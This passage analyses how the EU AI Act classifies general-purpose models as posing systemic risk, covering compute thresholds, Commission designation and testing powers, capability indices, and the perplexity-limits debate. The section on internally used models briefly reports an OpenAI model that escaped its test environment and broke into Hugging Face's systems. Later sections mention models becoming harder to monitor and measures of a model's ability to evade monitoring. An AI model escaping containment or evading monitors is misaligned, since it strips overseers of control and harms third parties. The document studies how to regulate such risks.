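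If a model is popular enough, the Commission could rely on its reach instead, since Article 51(1)(b) covers models with capabilities "or an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced models. This works better for a model behind a paid service than for one like DeepSeek-V3, whose parameters anyone can download. People who run their own copies don't have to register with the developer, so a count of registered users can miss much of the model's use.

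Article 52(4) also lets the Commission specify and update the annex criteria by delegated act. It could, for example, name particular benchmarks there without making classification automatic for models that reach a certain score. This might be a good first use for an imperfect test, because a borderline score would only give the Commission a reason to look more closely, and the Commission would still have to justify each designation.

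#### When designation takes effect

The heavier duties begin only when the Commission informs the provider of its decision, which may be too late to prevent some harms. A provider that has already published the model's parameters can still assess the risks and report incidents, but it can't recall the copies people have downloaded. The compute presumption avoids this problem for larger models because it can apply during training.

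A provider has a clearer way to get systemic-risk status removed if the European Commission designated its model than if the model was classified because of its training compute. Six months after designation, the provider can ask the Commission to reassess the model. The request must contain objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision, and the Commission must consider it but doesn't have to reassess the model. If the Commission reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again.

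Suppose the Commission had designated DeepSeek-V3 in January 2025. That July, DeepSeek could have asked for the model to be removed from the class because newer models were much better. Meta couldn't have made the same request for Llama, even though Llama was the weaker model. There is no good reason for this difference, since a provider whose model entered the class because of a rough proxy has at least as strong a claim to reassessment as one whose model the Commission examined individually.

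### Finding and testing the model

Someone has to notice a capable model before the Commission can designate it, and the scientific panel is the obvious candidate. As adopted in 2024, Article 90 lets the panel send the AI Office a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions in Article 51.

Article 52(4) provides for designation after an alert under Article 90(1)(a), which covers concrete risk. If the panel found only that a model matched the frontier on benchmarks, its alert would fall under Article 90(1)(b), which Article 52(4) doesn't mention. This slightly awkward drafting shouldn't matter much in practice, because the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative and could use the panel's findings as evidence.

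The Commission's power to evaluate models has a more important gap. As adopted, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model to check whether its provider is complying with the Act, when information from the provider isn't enough, or to investigate the risks of a model already classified as having systemic risk. A capable model that hasn't been classified this way doesn't fit either purpose well. The Commission could say it was checking whether the provider should have notified it, but its own guidelines indicate that a provider below the compute threshold has no duty to notify. An alert from the scientific panel would provide a firmer basis, because Article 90 then lets the Commission use its investigative powers to assess the matter.

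The Commission can test many models without using its powers under Article 92, by downloading open models or paying for access. Hobbhahn and colleagues tested 33 models without those powers, and a small team could keep a similar table for new releases. Formal access matters more when ordinary access isn't enough to draw out a model's full abilities.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, allows the European Commission to request access to a model's parameters, source code and hosting infrastructure, including every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. The provider must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. It may also have to switch off logging so that it can't record what the testers do.

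These rules address some of the problems with evaluations. Testers with employee-level access could use the company's own harness, which might have raised a model's score on ARC-AGI-3 by tens of points. Without logs, a provider would find it harder to learn the Commission's private questions and train later models on them. But the regulation doesn't name any benchmarks, explain how to compare a result with those of other models, or specify what result would put a model in the class.

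The Commission can hire independent experts to run the tests, and it can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. When judging an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts with the provider concerned "or any other provider" over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. The rule is sensible, but it may exclude some of the most experienced people, because the leading labs often hire outside evaluators to test their models.

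In urgent cases the European Commission can also order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage. The Commission needs at least a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act. For a capable model below the compute threshold, that finding depends on which duties the provider had. The Commission might have to rely on a breach of the lighter duties that apply to all general-purpose models, such as keeping documentation.

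#### Models that companies use only internally

High compute or benchmark scores may not be enough to bring a model under the Act's duties if the company never releases it. 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary on a Chinese business site, discusses an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment in the summer of 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The commentary points out that the Act's definition excludes models used for research before release, and that the duties in Chapter V depend on a provider placing a model on the EU market. It is therefore debatable whether those duties covered the OpenAI model, which the company was still testing and didn't intend to release.

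Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The guidelines also treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its main training run. This makes sense for a model headed to market, but it is less clear that the Commission could designate a model that a company intended to keep for itself, however capable it was.

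### What a presumption at 10^26 would have missed

The Council presidency's draft of 28 November 2023 set the compute presumption at 10^26 operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. Those models would have fallen below the draft's threshold.

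A model that advances the frontier has high-impact capabilities on almost any reading of Article 3(64). But under the November draft, the law wouldn't have presumed this for most of the year's Claude models. Somebody would have had to test them, or the AI Office would have had to designate them, without an official benchmark. The capability test would have become the main way to classify a leading AI company's models.

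backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic as adding that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26. According to backslashN, Anthropic also clarified that its figures include post-training. That makes them more comparable with the legal total, although the legal total also includes the generation of synthetic training data.

The disclosure doesn't show that any of these models were below the Act's threshold of 10^25, and at least some were probably above it. IT之家 reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said lowering regulatory thresholds from 10^26 to 10^25 could bring more Claude models into scope. That would require some Claude models to fall between the two thresholds.

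Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, gives a rough idea of where some of them may fall. In 2025 Anthropic told the academic Ethan Mollick that it wasn't a 10^26 model and had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, according to a note quoted by Simon Willison. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic price of $7 million for 10^25 operations, $30 million would buy about 4 × 10^25. At three or four times that price, it would buy about 10^25. So the Act's presumption may well have covered Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but not by a wide margin.

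Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a training-compute threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers. It had previously supported 10^26 as a starting point in SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. McCandlish argued that a threshold of 10^26 on its own could miss capable models, and said relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside the scope of regulation. He expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because Anthropic believes it trains its models more efficiently. If he is right, the recommendation would put Anthropic at a relative disadvantage, which makes its argument a little more credible.

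The figures support the negotiators' choice of 10^25 over 10^26. But if frontier models can already be trained with considerably less than 10^26 operations, further improvements in training methods could bring some of them below 10^25, and the compute presumption would then miss them too.

#### Outsiders can misjudge which side a model is on

Anthropic says that people outside the company have generally overestimated its training compute. Vladimir Nesov, who commented on backslashN's post, had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Claude Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations. After the disclosure, he thought some of these models were probably below 10^26 and considered how his estimates would change if the true figure were four times lower. These are guesses, because the disclosure doesn't identify the models below 10^26.

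An error of this size could also hide a disagreement between compute and capability. Suppose a member of the scientific panel overestimates a model's training compute by a factor of four. If the true figure is between 2.5 × 10^24 and 10^25, they will think the presumption already applies and may see no need for an alert. DeepSeek-V3's training compute falls in that range, though DeepSeek published enough information to prevent the mistake.

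#### The same training loss, different capabilities

Anthropic's disclosure also gives some reason to doubt the chain from compute through loss to capability that Heim and Koessler describe. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss after pre-training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on AECI, Anthropic's internal index of capability.

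OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower pre-training loss than the company's reasoning model o3, but scored 137 against o3's 149. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model gets feedback on how well it does at tasks, can explain both comparisons. It can make a model much more capable without improving the loss recorded after pre-training.

Radar Digital notes that the two companies measure loss on different data and that the capability scores come from different test setups. The comparisons within each company avoid the first problem but not necessarily the second. They also don't directly compare capability with compute as the Act counts it, which includes reinforcement learning. A large enough increase in reinforcement learning would raise both the Act's total and the model's capability. The evidence is strongest against relying on pre-training compute alone, as Heim and Koessler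 recommended.

The evaluation group METR estimates that OpenAI's pre-training loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did between 2022 and 2025. Measured capability hasn't accelerated as much, and researchers don't yet agree on why. Loss can therefore improve faster than measured capability as well as more slowly, so a regulator couldn't correct the compute presumption just by adding a constant allowance for better methods.

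### The enforcement record by December 2026

The best-documented step so far is the AI Office's round of information requests in August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests on 29 August. According to 虎嗅网, this was the first enforcement action against model providers that the Commission had confirmed. The requests went to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other providers, but the Commission didn't publish the full list.

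By that account, Virkkunen described the recipients as providers of the most advanced models. If she meant this in the legal sense, the group is much larger than the "handful" of companies in the Commission's older questions and answers. But she may have been speaking loosely, and receiving a request doesn't put a provider's model in the class.

The replies could still reveal disagreements between compute and capability. A provider might report 6 × 10^24 operations but benchmark results near the frontier, or 3 × 10^25 operations but poor results. The AI Office could then investigate, but the public might never hear about it.

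Article 52 requires the European Commission to ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published and to keep it up to date, while protecting confidential business information. It doesn't require the Commission to publish notifications, providers' arguments or its reasons for accepting or rejecting them. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell how many providers have notified the Commission or whether any has successfully rebutted the presumption.

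Even a complete list might not show whether the capability test had ever been decisive, because Article 52 doesn't require the list to include how each model entered the class. A model trained with less than 10^25 operations must have entered by a route other than the compute threshold, but outsiders could tell only if they knew its compute. If a model above the threshold were missing from the list, its provider might have won a rebuttal or might have failed to notify the Commission. Publishing each model's route into the class, with a short summary of any disputed decision, would let people check how often compute and measured capability disagree without revealing much about how a company trains its models.

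## Could evaluated capability replace compute as the main trigger?

If compute and measured capability often gave different results, the Commission could give capability more weight without a new law, but it could not drop compute altogether.

### What the Commission can change by itself

Article 51(3) lets the European Commission use delegated acts to "amend the thresholds" in the article's first two paragraphs and to "supplement benchmarks and indicators". The Commission could therefore raise or lower the 10^25 threshold, and it could also name a benchmark and a score that counts as matching the most advanced models. The 2025 guidelines already allow for this, since their list of notification triggers applies only until a delegated act changes it.

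The Commission's power does not seem to cover deleting the compute presumption, rewriting the definition of high-impact capabilities or making providers below the threshold test their models. The Commission also could not make the presumption ineffective by raising the threshold to, say, 10^30 operations, because it may change the thresholds only so that they "reflect the state of the art", and a figure far beyond any existing model would not do that. A full switch from compute to evaluation would therefore need an amendment to the Act.

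Even updating the threshold is difficult, because it isn't obvious whether to raise or lower it. Heim and Koessler point out that better training methods would justify lowering it, while a finding that the models it covers pose little risk would justify raising it. The direction also depends on the threshold's purpose. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. A threshold meant to track that level would have to fall from 10^25 to about 1.1 × 10^24 in two years. If the largest training runs grew fourfold a year over the same period, a threshold meant to pick out the leaders would have to rise to 1.6 × 10^26.

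The second purpose fits the Act's relative definition better. But a compute threshold of 1.6 × 10^26 would have missed some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026. Updating the threshold sensibly requires measuring capability first.

Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission must consult experts designated by each member state, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI*. It then notifies the Parliament and the Council, which have three or six months to object. They can shorten this period if both say early that they won't object. Otherwise, an act notified on 1 February 2027 would enter into force in May or August. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the frontier would move by 3.5 to 7 points in that time.

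If the Parliament or the Council revoked the Commission's power, acts already in force would remain valid. The Commission must also report on the delegation at least nine months before the five-year period ends, as activemind.legal's *Article 97* shows. That puts the deadline around the start of November 2028. If there were still no benchmark by then, that would be a natural time to explain why.

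Official statements in 2025 favoured compute. In April the AI Office called benchmarks too immature, and the July guidelines left the choice of tools to later acts. By late 2026 officials were at least following capability closely. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that on 16 November the AI Office gave the Act's Advisory Forum an overview of developments in capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. None of this is a proposal to change Article 51, and the consultation Uuk lists that month concerned a template for assessing effects on fundamental rights.

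### Three designs

A regulator that wanted to rely more on evaluation could use compute to choose which models to test, publish a capability index with a threshold, or set fixed thresholds for particular dangerous capabilities. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| | Compute filter, then evaluation | Capability index | Dangerous-capability thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Timing** | first notice before training, result afterwards | mostly after training | after training, sometimes months later |
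| **Cost** | moderate, since few models need testing | low for question-and-answer tests, higher for agent tests | high, especially for trials with people |
| **Legal certainty** | high for the filter, lower for the evaluation | good far from the threshold, poor near it | poor until someone standardises the tests |
| **Resistance to gaming** | good at the filter | poor near the threshold | poor if a low score keeps a model out |
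| **Models missed** | capable models below the filter | models dangerous in one skill only | models with dangers nobody has listed |
| **Models wrongly caught** | few, if evaluation can release them | capable but harmless models | those whose test results exaggerate real-world help |

### Compute first, then evaluation

Heim and Koessler, the main advocates of the first design, argue that a filter must rest on something easy to measure early in a model's life, which for now rules out capability evaluations. When a model crosses the filter, regulators should get information about it, and its developer should have to spend money on understanding the risks. Compute alone could justify precautions until evaluation results are available, if the regulator can lift those precautions later.

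The Act attaches all the heavier duties to the compute filter. In a purer version of a capability trigger, crossing a lower compute threshold would lead only to a test, which would decide whether the model belonged in the class. With a filter at 10^24 operations, the figure Bas recommended in 2023, both Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 would have gone to evaluation. With GPT-4o as the reference model, DeepSeek-V3 would have entered the class and Llama would have stayed out. Under the present compute threshold, Llama is presumed to be in the class and DeepSeek-V3 is not.

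The Commission can't create this version by delegated act. It could lower the threshold to 10^24, but every model above that would then face the full duties until its provider won a rebuttal. The Commission could achieve part of the same effect by reconsidering rebuttals once a model is finished and real test results exist.

Critics object that the filter misses models trained unusually efficiently, and that such models may become more common. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), says that a very large part of the speed-up in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Heim and Koessler reply that the relationship between compute and risk may weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust. The change may be gradual across the industry, but not at a company with a secret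 method. The filter therefore needs a backstop, such as testing any released model that performs surprisingly well.

A lower filter would also cost more to run because it means more evaluations, and Stan put the Commission's evaluation unit at 36 people in July 2026. Providers could run the tests themselves, with cheap tests first so that most models drop out early, as in the JRC proposal, but the regulator would then have to check their results. Uuk describes an open letter in which three AI policy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, ask the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims about compute and evaluation results. Their reason is that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. This reform would help under any of the three designs, and it needs money and staff more than new law.

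### A published index with a threshold

The index arguably comes closest to what Article 51(1)(a) describes, since it compares models by what they can do. Google argued for benchmarks rather than compute in 2023, and Hobbhahn and colleagues later showed how such an index could be calculated. The Commission could probably adopt one as a benchmark or indicator through a delegated act, so this design needs the least new legislation.

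A fixed score would soon be out of date. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast in the latest two years it examined as in the two years before. A threshold set relative to the top score would last longer. For example, the class could include every model within ten points of the leader. The threshold would have been 159 when GPT-6 Astra held the record at 169, and would have risen to 164 when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. Claude Fable 5 would have left the class that day if its score was still 162.5, as it was in September.

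Such a rule needs no new delegated act each time a better model appears, but it makes a provider's duties depend on when a competitor releases a model. The regulator could reduce this effect by letting models leave the category only after, say, a year below the threshold.

Critics can also point to the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. At 14 points a year, that interval covers about half a year of progress at the frontier. The best reply is to build the uncertainty into the rule. The rule would cover models whose whole interval was above the threshold and exclude those whose whole interval was below it, and the regulator would test the rest more thoroughly. Much of the disagreement would then be about whether providers must comply during the extra testing. The Act requires them to comply in the equivalent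 situation under the compute threshold, and the same approach would work here.

Timing is harder to fix. Some duties, such as protecting the model from theft, matter during training, when nobody can score the model on the index with much confidence.

An index could improve the compute threshold even if it never became a trigger. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* describes combining capability scores with training compute to estimate how much progress came from larger training runs and how much from better software. Outside researchers have to guess the compute of many closed models, but the Commission receives the figures when providers notify it and can ask for others, so it could do this calculation better. Adjusting the threshold this way would revive the Spanish presidency's idea from October 2023 that measured capability should determine the compute threshold.

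### Fixed thresholds for dangerous capabilities

The third design tests whether a model can do something specific and dangerous, regardless of what other models can do. Many leading developers already use thresholds like this in their safety policies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says such policies specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards. One example is helping people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

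The Forum also describes a possible test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack. Only some of them have access to the model, and the testers compare how often each group succeeds.

Such trials are expensive for the precision they give. Suppose 10 percent of novices succeed without the model and 25 percent succeed with it. With 50 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is

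√(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 50 + 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.074

or 7.4 percentage points. The difference of 15 points is only about twice that. A hundred volunteers and a large effect would thus give barely convincing evidence about one danger from one model, possibly with an outdated way of prompting it.

This design follows risk more closely than the other two. A model wouldn't leave the class because a rival had improved, and a mediocre model with one dangerous skill would enter it. But that is also why the design doesn't fit the current law, which compares models with one another. The Commission could use dangerous-capability tests as evidence when designating a model, but it would still have to find capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the leading models. Designating a model solely because it reached a fixed level of danger would require new legislation.

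Companies justify releasing a model partly by showing that its risk is below some upper bound. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that they are running out of tests hard enough to show this. It suggests measuring models on problems that nobody has solved, such as the open problems in FrontierMath, whose answers models can't have memorised. But failing to solve an open problem in mathematics is poor evidence that a model can't help someone make a pathogen.

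The shortage of tests hard enough to rule out dangerous capabilities matters less for a legal trigger than for a decision to release a model. To put a model in the systemic-risk class, a regulator needs evidence that it can do something dangerous, and a test that models pass easily may still provide that. The shortage matters when a provider wants to keep its model out of the class. If no available test can show that the model is below the threshold, the law could treat it as above. This would catch some harmless models, but they would at least get an evaluation.

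The list of dangers may also be incomplete. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) expects further transformative capabilities from coming models, but writes that he doesn't know what they will be and that "we may not be testing for them today". A general measure can flag a model even when nobody has identified the specific danger, which is a good reason to combine fixed thresholds with an index or a compute filter.

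### The perplexity debate

Pachocki's essay, published on 22 November 2026, started a debate about whether the industry could agree on one measure of capability. He proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for example by developing a successor to today's methods for monitoring a model's written reasoning.

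Perplexity is another way of expressing loss. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens between which a model is undecided:

perplexity = e^loss

A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4 and a loss of about 1.39. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and that OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. These scores are losses because they are logarithms of perplexity. Pachocki expects the next transformative capabilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.7.

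Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and proof of sufficient safeguards before anyone passes each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the post doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The education researcher Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh for an opening proposal, but a law would have to specify the three things Constantin lists.

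Perplexity does have real advantages. A developer can measure it before the later stages of training, and it has gone on improving while many benchmarks have reached their ceilings. Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He published Anthropic's own curve on 4 December and offered to work on shared measures. But he thinks loss has three drawbacks as a basis for limits, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises:

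- it leaves out what models gain from reinforcement learning;
- developers can move the number by changing the training set-up or the format of the test;
- a cap would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

The evidence for the first is strong. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have losses of about 0.904 and 0.902 but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, also have similar losses. A law that classified models by loss would have treated GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 as nearly equal.

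The second drawback partly reflects how labs split text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 120, but one lab divides the passage into 150 tokens and the other into 200. The first lab reports a loss of 0.8 per token. The second reports 0.6, which would put its model past Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.7. Davidmanheim (2026) objects in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic's models would look closer to any shared limit than they are. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead would fix this, but it wouldn't settle which text to test on or how to keep that text out of the training data.

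It is less certain how much a cap would shift effort elsewhere. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. Their capability scores still rose 52 percent as fast as the open-weight frontier (95 percent interval, 35 to 75 percent). If the same held for closed models, a cap on perplexity would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially since companies under a cap would put more effort into whatever the cap didn't limit. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) similarly notes that labs could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

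OpenAI's proposal and Kaplan's reply are about limits that developers would agree not to cross, while Article 51 determines which models carry extra duties. A company has a stronger reason to work around such a limit than around a duty to evaluate and report, so a legal trigger for those duties should distort training less.

Any single measure used as a trigger has the same weakness, because developers can improve models in ways it doesn't capture. The Act's compute total includes reinforcement learning, which is the biggest gap in perplexity, but not the computation a model uses when it answers. A benchmark index captures gains from both, but only on the skills it tests. Perplexity could still serve as one "indicator" under Article 51(1)(a), particularly as an early warning that a model trained with little compute is unusually strong.

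Kaplan would combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The research measure describes a company as much as a model. So do the three measures in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which cover AI's share of research, the oversight of AI agents and the allocation of compute. A regulator could use these measures to decide which companies to watch, but Article 51 classifies models, so using the measures as triggers would again need new legislation.

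A law that uses several measures must also specify how many a model has to meet. Suppose there are three independent tests, each of which wrongly includes 5 percent of the models that should be excluded and misses 10 percent of those that should be included. If meeting any one test is enough, about 14 percent are wrongly included and only 0.1 percent are missed. If a model must meet all three, almost none are wrongly included but 27 percent are missed. The errors of real tests overlap, so the difference would be smaller. Requiring only one test suits a decision to examine a model more closely, where a false alarm leads to some extra testing. It is harder to justify for imposing every duty in Article 55.
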